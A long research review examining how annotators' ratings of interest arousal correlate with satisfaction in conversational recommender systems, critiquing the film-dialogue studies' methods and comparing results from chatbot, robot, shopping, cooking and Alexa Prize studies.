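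The second response mattered for a simpler reason. Siro and colleagues observed that recommenders usually asked about the user's tastes in the first exchange and made their first suggestion in the second. A bad suggestion then often meant that the recommender had misunderstood what the user wanted.

Because of this asymmetry, high interest arousal could help developers identify conversations that went well, but to find failures, they would do better to check whether the early suggestions were relevant.

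### The last exchange and the annotators' comments

Overall satisfaction depended most on how the conversation ended. In the 2023 study, satisfaction with the third response had a correlation of 0.51 with overall satisfaction, compared with 0.35 for the first response and 0.30 for the second. The pattern was much weaker for relevance, with correlations of 0.25 for the first response, 0.18 for the second and 0.27 for the third. Siro and colleagues cite earlier studies of voice assistants and web search in which recent interactions also mattered most.

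This need not mean that people forget the beginning. In a conversation about films, the user often accepts a suggestion near the end. Because the annotators judged each response by the user's reply, they could often see by the third response whether the user had found a film. Consistent with this, satisfaction with the third response also had the highest correlation with task completion (0.47) and interest arousal (0.43).

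The written comments also support this. Siro and colleagues collected 200 of them in 2022 and looked for themes beyond the six aspects. The most common theme was success in the last interaction, at 10.8%. One annotator wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end". Natural conversation came up in 5.4% of the comments, the user's own behaviour in 4.2%, the system's expressing opinions in 2.4% and repetition in 1.8%. Siro and colleagues write that most annotators disliked hearing the system's opinions, but 2.4% of 200 comments is only about five. The 2023 article gives identical percentages, so they probably describe the original comments.

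Annotators also forgave delays. Of the dialogues in which the system needed more than three exchanges to find a suitable film, 64% were satisfactory in 2022 and 62% in 2023, and the comments suggest that annotators judged the system by whether it found a film in the end. The 2023 instructions partly guaranteed this result, since they told annotators to give 4 out of 5 to a system that met the user's interest but took extra turns.

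Siro and colleagues concluded from the ratings and comments that chit-chat can interest users further when they already like a recommendation, but can make matters worse when the system has failed to meet their expectations. The same amount of conversation may therefore go with high satisfaction in one dialogue and low satisfaction in another.

### Has anyone confirmed the result?

Siro's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems* (2025), reprints the 2023 study with the same correlations and regressions. It still calls interest arousal the strongest single aspect, although its table shows a higher R² for task completion. The 2023 article states that ReDial's creators used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. The thesis corrects this, describing the data as conversations between crowdworkers.

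Siro acknowledges that outside annotators may not feel as the users did and recommends repeating the study with real users. The thesis does not include such a study, and its later experiments on rating dialogues cover relevance, usefulness, interestingness and explanation quality, but not interest arousal.

No other research group appears to have repeated the measurement either. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) cites the first study, but for its finding that satisfaction varies between dialogues and annotators. The closest later work is *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), which has separate ratings for novelty and explainability, the two qualities that interest arousal combines. Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's α (which, like kappa, corrects for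 chance) of 0.22 for novelty, 0.19 for explainability and 0.28 for satisfaction. Averaging several annotators' ratings of each dialogue raised the reliability to 0.59, 0.55 and 0.69, so a replication that relies on annotators would need several per dialogue.

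## How far can the interest-arousal correlations be trusted?

People rated both interest arousal and satisfaction, so the rank correlations between the two (0.79 and 0.62) depend on the rating procedure. Some features of that procedure probably raised the correlations and others lowered them. The most serious problem is that the two ratings were not independent, because the same annotator gave both after reading the same user replies, and the 2023 instructions tied both to whether the user liked a film.

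### One annotator, two ratings

A halo effect can occur when someone rates several qualities of the same thing, with their general impression influencing each rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated their men. Ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly than he thought the qualities themselves could. An annotator who likes a dialogue may likewise rate it higher on every question.

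Halo effects are one form of what psychologists call common-method bias, in which measurements made in the same way tend to share errors. Some people give high marks to everything, and others try to keep their answers consistent. Such habits raise the correlation between two ratings even when the underlying qualities are unrelated. Suppose a general impression, unrelated to either quality, accounted for 30% of the variance in each rating (a made-up figure). A true correlation of 0.43 would then appear as 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 = 0.60, about the Pearson correlation for interest arousal in 2023.

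Interest arousal was on the second page with the overall impression, so the page break between the two sets of questions limited such effects only for relevance and interestingness. Sharing a page with the overall impression may be one reason most aspects on the second page had higher correlations. In 2023, Siro and colleagues told annotators to base the overall rating on their ratings of the aspects. An annotator who did so was partly summarising earlier answers, which raises the correlation with every aspect. The article does not list this among its limitations.

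Two comparisons suggest that the bias was modest for ratings of single responses. If a general impression of the dialogue had shaped every rating, ratings of different responses in the same dialogue would have been strongly correlated. In 2023 these correlations were weak, ranging from −0.01 to 0.13 for relevance and from 0.16 to 0.23 for satisfaction.

The other comparison comes from an experiment in Siro's thesis, in which crowdworkers rated each aspect of a response in a separate task and two experts rated satisfaction. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.56 with relevance and 0.31 to 0.39 with interestingness, depending on what the crowdworkers could see. When the same annotators gave both ratings in 2023, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.31, so using different raters made little difference. However, the experts may have rated only a few responses. Siro marks the thesis experiment's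 0.31 as not significant, but any correlation above about 0.20 would have been significant if the experts had rated all 100 responses.

Neither comparison covers interest arousal, which annotators rated next to the overall impression. Siro also found some halo effect in the thesis experiment, where several crowdworkers let a film's relevance to the request sway their rating of how interesting the response was.

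### Overlapping definitions

Under the 2023 instructions, interest arousal overlaps with overall satisfaction as well as with task completion. Annotators were supposed to rate overall satisfaction 4 or 5 if the user liked the recommendations, 3 if the user expressed no opinion, and 1 or 2 if the user disliked them. An annotator who gave the highest rating for interest arousal could therefore hardly give less than a 4 overall.

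Rules like these can produce a high correlation on their own. In a hypothetical set of 100 dialogues rated on the 2023 scales, the system persuades the user to watch an unfamiliar film in 70. Interest arousal is 4 in all of these, and overall satisfaction is 4 in half and 5 in the other half. In the remaining 30, the user accepts nothing, and both ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 3 with no relation between them. Interest arousal is unrelated to satisfaction within each group, but Pearson's r across all 100 dialogues is 0.79.

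The option "not applicable", which counted as 1 on the scale, has the opposite effect. Suppose 30 of the 70 satisfied users accepted a film they already knew about. Their satisfaction stays at 4 or 5, but their interest arousal drops to 1, and r falls from 0.79 to 0.21. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how many users wanted something new. This could explain part of the decline between 2022, when the scale had no such option, and 2023.

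Siro and colleagues acknowledge that success in the last exchange affects task completion and interest arousal as well as satisfaction. One way to reduce the overlap is to compare only dialogues with similar task completion. The partial correlation does this:

(r₁ − r₂ · r₁₂) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between interest arousal and satisfaction (0.60), r₂ is the correlation between task completion and satisfaction (0.64), and r₁₂ is the correlation between interest arousal and task completion (0.63). The result is 0.33, a little over half of the original correlation. This adjustment may remove too much, because a user who becomes interested in a film is more likely to accept it, and that is a real benefit of arousing interest. It may also remove too little, because a three-point rating of task completion is a crude measure of how happy the user was with the film.

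A cleaner method would be to have annotators rate the system's messages with the user's replies hidden. Researchers could also calculate the correlation only for dialogues in which the user accepted a film. Siro and colleagues have published their ratings, so the second check would need no new data.

### Judging someone else's satisfaction

The annotators also had to infer satisfaction from what users wrote, and the users' own ratings might have differed. Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, show how much the two kinds of rating can differ. Twenty-five older adults in Sweden each talked for about seven minutes with a robot that used a language model to converse on any subject, then filled in a questionnaire. Three researchers, all native speakers with relevant expertise, watched the videos and rated each participant's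 enjoyment from 1 to 5, after spending four hours agreeing on what to look for.

| Participant's own rating | Rank correlation with annotators' enjoyment rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the conversation | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Fun to talk to the robot | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Conversation was interesting | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Did not feel strange | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Only the last correlation is significant at the 0.05 level. Annotators apparently noticed discomfort more easily than interest, but the sample is too small to be sure. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.01 to 0.68 for satisfaction and −0.32 to 0.47 for interest, and the two correlations do not differ significantly from each other. If the participants' own ratings of satisfaction and interest had a correlation of 0.57, the average that the questionnaire's reliability implies, the Williams test gives t = 1.67, below the 2.07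 needed for significance.

When the annotators and a participant disagreed, either could have been wrong. One participant told the robot about seeing UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they believed this. The participant fidgeted, tried twice to change the subject and finally appealed to the experimenters. The annotators rated this person's enjoyment as low, but the participant rated the conversation highly. Irfan and colleagues suggest that the participant may have wanted to please the researchers or enjoyed the novelty of talking to a robot. Another participant laughed off the robot's many mistakes, and the annotators overestimated that person's enjoyment.

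Annotators of film dialogues have an easier task in one respect, since users often write whether they like a suggestion, but the annotators cannot see users' faces or hear their voices. In the bus information test described by Deriu and colleagues, experts' and users' ratings correlated at 0.66.

The correlation between interest arousal and users' own satisfaction is probably lower than the published figures, because annotators rated both interest arousal and satisfaction from the same text. If interest arousal contains no information about the user's satisfaction beyond what is in the annotator's satisfaction rating, the correlation can be estimated by multiplying two others: interest arousal with annotators' satisfaction ratings, and those ratings with users' own. The first was 0.62 in the 2023 study. The second was 0.66 in the bus test, which gives an estimate of 0.41, and 0.39 in the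 robot study, which gives 0.24.

Annotators may also substitute their own opinion for the user's. In 2022, Siro and colleagues told their annotators to rely on evidence in the dialogue rather than personal taste. But in the thesis experiment, some crowdworkers looked up film reviews and ignored the user's reaction. One explained a rating with "The movie seems to be liked by many so it is useful".

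### How much of the dialogue annotators see

Siro's thesis also tests how ratings change with the information annotators have. In one experiment, three annotators rated each of 40 responses from film dialogues after seeing zero, three or seven earlier exchanges. Those who saw none rated more responses as relevant. Siro attributes this to a positivity bias, meaning annotators without enough information tended to judge in the system's favour.

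Annotators agreed more about relevance when they saw more context, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.53 to 0.70. For usefulness, which they judged with the user's next message in view, agreement peaked at 0.68 with three earlier exchanges and fell to 0.56 with seven. Only about 15% of responses got the same usefulness rating with no context as with seven exchanges, fewer than the roughly one third expected from choosing among the three options at random.

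In the film studies, annotators rated interest arousal and satisfaction for the whole dialogue, but they rated the relevance and interestingness of each response after seeing only a short excerpt around it. This difference may have weakened the correlations of relevance and interestingness with satisfaction.

The experiment with 100 responses tested whether seeing the user's reaction affected crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers rated responses from 0 to 100, either with or without the user's next message.

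| Aspect | Median rating, without → with reaction | Kappa, without → with | Correlation with experts' satisfaction rating, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 → 50 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 → 22 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.42 |

Crowdworkers rated the same system response as more interesting when they could see the user's reaction to it. Some also rated an unsuitable film as highly relevant because the user had accepted it. The user's reaction therefore influenced ratings that were supposed to describe the system. Showing the reaction increased the correlations for usefulness and interestingness and slightly decreased them for the other two aspects.

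Siro did not include interest arousal in either experiment. The definition of interest arousal depends more on the user's reply than the definition of interestingness does, so hiding the reply would probably change interest arousal ratings at least as much as interestingness ratings.

### Two people talking about films

All the recommenders in these dialogues were people. People misunderstand requests less often than many automated systems do, so very bad conversations were probably scarce. This would lower the correlations, since it is harder to detect a relation when most dialogues are fairly good. Suppose a mixture of good and bad systems had 1.5 times the spread in interest arousal, while the straight line linking it to satisfaction stayed the same. A correlation of 0.60 would then rise to

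1.5 × 0.60 / √(1 + 0.60² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.75

With automated systems, however, satisfaction might depend mostly on whether the system understood the request at all. Understanding could then overtake interest arousal.

The subject of the conversation also matters. Many people who ask for film recommendations want to discover something, and trying an unfamiliar film takes an evening at most. Someone who asks for the next train to Utrecht doesn't need an interesting alternative. The users were also crowdworkers playing a role, so they could promise to watch a film just to be polite, which would raise both measured interest arousal and satisfaction.

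The dialogues in the 2023 study were also nearly equal in length, at 12 or 13 turns, so the results do not show whether interest arousal matters as much in very short or very long conversations. Siro and colleagues noticed that dialogues with more than 20 turns tended to drift to other subjects, such as politics.

### Dialogues or individual ratings?

Neither article states whether each data point in the correlations was a dialogue or one annotator's rating of a dialogue. But in 2022, Siro and colleagues reported p < 0.01 for every correlation, including the ρ of 0.34 for interestingness. With 40 dialogues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to reach that level. If the p-values are right, the calculation must have used more than 40 data points, most likely the 200 individual ratings.

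The evidence for 2023 is weaker. The lowest ρ was 0.171, just under the 0.18 needed for p < 0.01 with 200 dialogues, but Siro and colleagues again report p < 0.01 for every correlation. They may have used individual ratings here as well, or the reported significance level may be slightly wrong for this one value.

Using individual ratings would make the correlation look more precise than it is. Each of the 32 annotators rated about six dialogues, so one unusual annotator could affect several. Random errors in individual ratings would lower the correlation, countering the increase from generous annotators.

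Anyone with the published ratings could calculate the correlation from the average ratings of each dialogue instead.

Combining the ratings into a single label avoids counting a dialogue several times, but it can introduce bias. In 2023, Siro and colleagues settled the remaining disagreements themselves, and people who know a study's hypothesis may unintentionally favour it. The article does not give the number of labels they settled.

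### Unreliable ratings

Random errors usually make a correlation too low, an effect known as attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for it in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability is the share of variance in a rating that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it from how well annotators agree. In the robot study, Irfan and colleagues found a reliability of 0.48 for one annotator's overall enjoyment rating and 0.73 for the average of three. If two qualities had a true correlation of 0.80 and were both rated with these reliabilities, the observed correlation would be 0.38 with one annotator and 0.58 with the average of three.

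The true correlation between interest arousal and satisfaction may not be higher than 0.79. The formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, and the 2022 figures give reason to doubt that. Fleiss' kappa for overall satisfaction was 0.412. If that were the reliability of a single rating and the errors were unrelated, the correlation could not exceed √0.412, or 0.64, even if interest arousal were measured perfectly. The observed correlation was well above this limit.

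There are three possible reasons. The correlation may come from dialogue averages after all. The average of five ratings would have a reliability of 5 × 0.412 / (1 + 4 × 0.412) = 0.78, which raises the limit to 0.88. Fleiss' kappa may also understate the reliability, because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Or related errors, such as those from a halo effect, may have pushed both ratings in the same direction. Correcting the 0.79 upwards would be a mistake, because we can't tell how much each contributed without recalculating from the original ratings.

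Attenuation also affects the ranking of the aspects, since annotators agree more about some than others. In Siro's experiment with 100 responses, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.70 for relevance but only between 0.22 and 0.28 for interestingness. Random error may partly explain why interestingness correlates weakly with satisfaction. Siro also found that agreement improved when annotators who saw no earlier exchanges got the message in which the user first stated their wishes. Kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for relevance and from 0.64 to 0.71 for usefulness. Summaries by GPT-4 helped less with relevance (0.60) and not at all with usefulness (0.63).

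### What causes what?

Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show that arousing users' interest makes them more satisfied. Siro and colleagues write that the aspects influence satisfaction, but they only observed existing conversations. At least three explanations fit their results:

- Interest raises satisfaction. The user enjoys hearing about an unfamiliar film and is more satisfied as a result.
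- A good suggestion raises both. The recommender picks a film that suits the user, who becomes interested and is also satisfied, but would have been just as satisfied with the bare title.
- Satisfaction colours the interest rating. The annotator sees that the user is happy and concludes that the recommender must have aroused their interest.

The explanations may all be partly true, but they have different consequences for design. If the first is correct, developers should improve how the system presents films. If the second is correct, they should improve how it chooses them. If the third is correct, the interest rating adds little information beyond the satisfaction rating.

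An experiment could separate them. Participants who want a film to watch that evening would first rate some films they know. The system would use these ratings to find two films they have never heard of, one likely to suit them well and one less well, and recommend one of the two at random. It would also choose at random between a plain description of the film and one written to arouse curiosity, both with the same facts and length. Participants would rate their own satisfaction. Separate annotators would rate interest arousal from the conversation, after the participant's real reply had been replaced with either a pleased or an indifferent one, chosen at random.

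| What the researchers change | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The description, for the same film | Participants are more satisfied with the intriguing version | Interest raises satisfaction |
| The film, with the same style of description | Both satisfaction and rated interest are higher for the better match | A good suggestion raises both |
| The reply, after the same system messages | Annotators rate interest arousal higher when the reply is pleased | Satisfaction colours the interest rating |

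Annotators would have to use the 2022 definition for the last test, because the 2023 rules let a pleased reply raise the rating.

The experiment would need only 175 participants for each style of description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in satisfaction of 0.3 standard deviations at the 0.05 level. Siro and colleagues call for studies that increase individual aspects and measure the effect on satisfaction. Researchers have done this for how engaging a chatbot is, but apparently not for interest arousal.

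Participants should rate their satisfaction again after watching the film. An intriguing description might make them happier with the conversation but more disappointed by the film, and a rating taken right after the conversation would not measure that disappointment.

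## Does rated interest go with satisfaction in other systems?

Nobody appears to have measured interest arousal outside film recommendation, but researchers have asked people how interesting or engaging they found other systems. People who give high ratings for interest usually give high ratings overall too. However, experiments that added small talk or fun facts had opposite results in different tasks, so the correlation doesn't mean that developers can raise satisfaction by adding them.

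### Interest and overall ratings

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, studied a program that trains people to negotiate. Participants worked through one scripted negotiation and rated two versions of each reply from the virtual character, one by a human writer and one by a language model. Overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.66 with interestingness, 0.57 with how well the reply continued the conversation, and 0.50 with naturalness.

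Other researchers asked users about their own conversations. For *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions* (2025), Kang, Freitas and colleagues placed a humanoid robot in a university lobby in Geneva and let people talk with it about anything they liked. *Substance over Style* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant chatted with five AI coaches. The table also includes the robot study by Irfan and colleagues and two older chatbot studies, by See and colleagues and by Mehri and Eskenazi (*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, 2020).

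| Study and system | Who rated | Question about interest | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues: negotiation training | 38 participants, 874 ratings of single replies | "Is the response dull/interesting?" (1–3) | Overall impression of the reply | ρ = 0.66 |
| Kang and colleagues: humanoid robot | 68 users, one conversation each | How interesting the conversation was (1–5) | Intention to talk to the robot again | r = 0.68 |
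| Irfan and colleagues: companion robot | 28 users, one conversation each | "The conversation with the robot was interesting" (1–5) | "I was satisfied with my conversation with the robot" | r ≈ 0.57, the average among four questions |
| *Substance over Style*: AI coaches | 31 users, 155 conversations | The agent "was realistic and engaging" (1–5) | Satisfaction with the agent | Regression coefficient 0.22 |
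| Mehri and Eskenazi: two chatbots and human partners | Five annotators for each of 124 conversations | "To the average person, is the response interesting?" (no, somewhat, yes) | Overall impression of the response | 16% of the total importance of eight qualities |
| See and colleagues: 28 versions of a chatbot | More than 100 users per version | How much the user enjoyed the chat (1–4) | How human the chatbot seemed | Engagingness close to human level, humanness well below |

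The correlation of 0.66 is far above the 0.34 and 0.17 that Siro and colleagues found for interestingness in film dialogues. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Lu and colleagues asked whether a reply was dull or interesting, while the film annotators had to look for small talk.

The overall question also began "Given your answers above". This wording probably raised the correlation with every aspect, as in the 2023 film study, so it does not explain why interestingness came first. But the lead of interestingness is less certain than it would be with 874 independent ratings, because the ratings came from 38 people judging 46 different replies. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between interestingness and fit with the conversation, the Williams test gives t = 3.7 if all 874 ratings are treated as independent and t = 0.8 if the sample size is 46. The appropriate value is probably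 somewhere in between.

The outcome in the Geneva study was the wish for another conversation, which is close to what many researchers mean by interestingness. Kang and colleagues conclude that interesting and natural conversation matters most for bringing people back. Interestingness had the highest correlation with that wish, ahead of naturalness (0.54) and human-likeness (0.52), but the data do not establish whether it matters more than naturalness. Their regression coefficients imply that the two correlate at about 0.37, and the Williams test then gives t = 1.5, below the 2.0 needed for significance.

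Users' feelings about the robot itself were less closely related to whether they wanted to talk to it again. They found it more pleasant, more approachable and less creepy after the conversation than before, but the size of these changes correlated with the intention to talk again at only 0.22, 0.23 and −0.06, and none of these correlations was significant.

The coaching result is harder to interpret because the question combined "realistic" with "engaging". Its coefficient was the largest in the regression at 0.22, but the coefficient for handling feedback well was almost the same (0.21). Users were less satisfied with a coach that often failed to recognise what they wrote (−0.11) or that explored the motivation behind their goal (−0.15). The negative coefficient for exploring motivation may come from a single unpopular coach that asked question after question and had a win rate of about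 3% (one user in 31).

### What the older chatbot studies add

Mehri and Eskenazi had annotators rate individual responses for eight qualities and fitted a regression that predicted the overall impression. Relevance had the largest share of the total importance at 18%, followed by interestingness at 16%, while engagingness had 7%. They calculated these percentages by raising e to the power of each regression weight and dividing by the sum, so the percentages are not shares of variance, and even a quality with a weight of zero would get a positive one. Eight equally important qualities would get 12.5% each. Interestingness and engagingness also overlap, so the weight for one may include what both contribute.

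Their data also show that interesting responses don't necessarily make a better conversation. Annotators rated single responses by Google's chatbot Meena as more interesting than those by human partners, at 2.58 against 2.35 out of 3, and better overall, at 4.19 against 3.85 out of 5. But they rated Meena's whole conversations lower, at 4.11 against 4.60 for the humans. Meena's lowest ratings for whole conversations were for discussing topics in depth, and it was also rated clearly lower than the humans on diversity and likeability.

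See and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing one feature of a chatbot at a time. When they made it use rarer words, which made its answers more specific, users found it more engaging and a better listener, but less fluent and less sensible. Separate judges compared pairs of conversations and found a version with moderately rare words more interesting than the standard version 76% of the time. They preferred a version with still rarer words in 84% of its comparisons, yet users rated the moderate version the most engaging. Past some point, rarer words probably made the chatbot more interesting without making it more enjoyable.

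The best setting also depended on which quality users were rating. Users found the chatbot most engaging when about 66% of its messages contained a question, but thought it listened best at 49%. Reducing repetition was the only change that improved every rating.

Such contrasts are useful because a halo effect alone would not produce them. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) compared ways of rating 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. They concluded that annotators can separate the aspects of a conversation better when they mark specific behaviours in each response, such as ignoring the user or contradicting an earlier statement, than when they give ratings from 1 to 5.

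### Small talk with a shop's chatbot

Sociable talk can get in the way when customers want help from a shop. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, asked 386 people to imagine needing help with an online order and to read a chat with the shop's AI representative. In one version, the representative immediately asked how it could help. In the other, it first sent six messages about the flu, including advice to stay vigilant around sick people and a question about booking a flu shot. Both versions ended with the same answer about the order.

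Readers of the flu version rated their satisfaction at 4.91 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.79 for the plain version, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (d = −0.62). If the ratings followed a bell curve and one reader of each version were chosen at random, the reader of the flu version would be the less satisfied of the two about 67% of the time.

The result was repeated in a second experiment with 387 people (5.27 against 5.90, d = −0.47). In a third, 388 participants could give the representative up to ten points that they believed were worth money. They gave 5.40 after small talk and 6.03 without it, a smaller effect (d = −0.21).

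Dharmaputri and colleagues attribute the effect to awkwardness, since readers of the small talk found it more surprising and more uncomfortable. But the small talk also delayed the help by six messages, which might annoy a customer with a missing parcel whatever the subject. A single sentence about the weather might not have the same effect. Participants also only read a scripted conversation, so they could not cut the small talk short as real customers might.

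In the fourth experiment, with 403 people, satisfaction was much higher when the small talk related to the purchase (4.92) than when it did not (3.69). Relevant small talk could be, for example, asking someone shopping for a coffee machine about their taste in coffee. This experiment had no version without small talk, so it doesn't show that relevant small talk is better than none.

### Interesting facts in the kitchen

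Amazon researchers had more success with a voice assistant that guides people through recipes. For *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024), Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues collected 1,379 facts about cooking, including that a dentist invented cotton candy in 1897. The assistant offered these facts to some users while they chose or cooked a recipe. Over six weeks, the researchers compared 150 conversations with facts to 300 without them.

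The average satisfaction rating was 40% higher with facts, and conversations were 37% longer. Users said they liked about 66% of the facts. Completed recipes and returning users each increased by 5%. Vedula and colleagues give no absolute ratings, but on a scale that ends at 5, a 40% increase is possible only if the average without facts was 3.57 or lower. That left plenty of room for improvement, so the same facts might add less to a better assistant.

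How the researchers chose the 150 conversations also matters. If they included only those in which a fact appeared, they left out users who gave up early, who were probably less satisfied. The article describes the comparison as an A/B test, in which the version a user gets should not depend on their behaviour, but it does not explain how users ended up in each group.

The assistant kept the facts short, at 13 words on average, tied them to the recipe and left several turns between them. During cooking, it asked permission before each one. Even so, human judges who read 50 of the conversations thought 22% of the turns with facts might bore, frustrate or distract the user. In a separate comparison, 60% of the time judges preferred the assistant to ask permission.

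### Satisfied programmers and wrong answers

In software work, people can be satisfied with an assistant that is often wrong. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot to check whether a health-records program met legal privacy requirements. Their average agreement with Copilot's verdicts was 3.27 out of 4, but its F1 score against experts' verdicts was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. In one case, Copilot pointed to the code for resetting a password as evidence that the program had a procedure for creating one, and the participant strongly agreed.

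The researchers then fitted the PARADISE formula to 32 dialogues. They began with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and repeatedly removed the least significant one until three were left:

| Feature of the dialogue | Standardised weight |
|---|---|
| Average number of words per response | −0.58 |
| Number of turns that supplied information | −0.49 |
| Number of turns in which the assistant took the initiative | +0.42 |

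Task success was the last predictor to drop out (p = 0.13). Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that assistants should be concise and proactive, but warn developers not to tune an assistant with this formula, because doing so might just make its wrong answers more convincing.

The advice to be brief is plausible, but the weights are fragile. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, some predictors could have been selected by chance. The number of information-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so its negative weight may mean only that people disliked long dialogues. A single dialogue supplied 12 of the 36 turns in which the assistant took the initiative. Task success was not a significant predictor, but the sample is too small to show that it was irrelevant. The result does fit the programmers' high ratings for inaccurate answers, since people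 who can't recognize a mistake have no reason to rate the answer lower.

### Differences between raters

Two people can rate the same conversation differently because one is more generous. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues tested whether personality affects ratings by having an Amazon chatbot tell users a story with personality questions built into it. At one point, the narrator noticed someone who looked sad and asked whether the user would have gone over to them.

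Among 195 users, more agreeable people gave higher ratings (β = 0.32, p = 0.02). The relation between extraversion and ratings was not significant (p = 0.10). Together the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variance in ratings. That may be an underestimate, since the study measured agreeableness with two questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent.

The chatbot told the story only to users who agreed to hear it, and these users rated their conversations at 3.63, compared with 3.00 for those who declined. Papangelis and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be more willing both to hear a story and to give a good rating. Users who accepted the story were also more likely to leave a rating (44% against 32%). A similar bias could affect interest arousal, since people who agree to try an unfamiliar film may also tend to give high ratings, whatever the system does.

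Differences in how generously people rate may also have inflated the 0.66 correlation in the negotiation study, which pooled ratings from 38 people. The coaching regression avoided this problem by adjusting for each user's general level of satisfaction.

Even one person's answers depend on how the researcher asks. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chat they had just had, and software rated their satisfaction from what they wrote. The same people's own ratings were much more lenient and correlated only weakly with the opinions they had expressed in the interview. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues for asking the original user about each response, because a rating of the whole conversation can hide the few turns that decided whether that person was satisfied.

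AI models are a cheaper source of ratings, but they reproduce users' opinions unevenly. In the coaching experiment, a Gemini model's agreement with users ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 across four sets of questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts' agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.52. The model agreed with users most on whether the coach helped set specific goals, which is easier to check in a transcript than whether the user felt understood.

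In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models transcripts from Irfan's robot study and asked them to estimate the participants' own answers. Depending on the model, the estimates correlated with those answers at 0.34 to 0.67 for interest and 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction. The human annotators' enjoyment ratings correlated with the same answers at only 0.09 and 0.39. All five models overestimated both interest and satisfaction on average.

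The models' ratings of how comfortable participants felt correlated negatively with the participants' own ratings (−0.44 to −0.67). Lockwood and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise strangeness. A scale reversed by mistake could also explain it, since participants who enjoyed the conversation generally found it less strange, and the models' ratings of enjoyment were fairly accurate.

### What depends on the task

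The most consistent pattern is that higher interest ratings go with higher overall ratings. This holds in film recommendation, training, coaching and open conversation, among both users and annotators. The strength of the relation varies with how the questions are worded, and no study shows convincingly that interest matters more than every other aspect.

When people want help, usefulness matters at least as much as interest. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, meeting the user's needs correlated more strongly with the other aspects than any other aspect did. The coaching researchers likewise found that a good manner improved the experience only when the advice had substance. One participant said an agent completed many of the tasks but did not do them well.

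The effect of adding something interesting or sociable varies the most from task to task. The cooking assistant and the shop's chatbot differed in at least three ways that could explain their opposite results. The cooking assistant's facts were about the recipe, while the chatbot's small talk had nothing to do with the order. Cooking takes time, so a short diversion may be welcome, whereas the shop's customer was waiting for an answer. The cooking assistant also usually asked first, while the chatbot started talking about the flu without asking.

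Of these three, researchers have tested only relevance for its effect on satisfaction in a controlled experiment. The judges' preference for asking permission is weaker evidence because they were not cooking. An experiment could vary all three in the same assistant, for example by offering a related or unrelated fact, with or without asking permission, while the oven heats up or while the user waits for an answer.

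## Do longer conversations and return visits mean satisfied users?

To test whether longer conversations or return visits indicate satisfaction, researchers need logged conversations that users have rated. The Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for social chatbots, produced hundreds of thousands of these. Longer conversations got slightly higher ratings on average, but the correlation was too weak to predict the rating of any single conversation well. Longer conversations can even be associated with lower satisfaction when people use an assistant to get something done.

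### Twenty minutes of conversation

The first Alexa Prize chatbots opened to the public in May 2017. The goal, according to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), was a chatbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes. People who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of 15 university chatbots at random and could stop at any time. The device then asked for a rating from one to five stars. Average ratings alone decided two of the three finalists. The builders of *Ericson*, a later entrant, describe the number of turns as a secondary factor in the competition.

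By the end of the 2017 semifinals, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, far short of 20 minutes, and only one in ten lasted longer than 5 minutes 43 seconds. The finalists' average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45 over the competition, while their median conversation length grew by only 14%. Their 90th-percentile length grew by 57%, so most of the additional talk was in the longer conversations.

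Conversation length also depended on who was talking. The 2017 winner, Sounding Board, talked with the competition's final judges for 10 minutes 22 seconds on average, and they gave it 3.17 out of 5. Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, reports that members of the public who rated it talked for 4 minutes 30 seconds but gave it 3.65. The judges probably talked longer because their job was to evaluate the chatbot.

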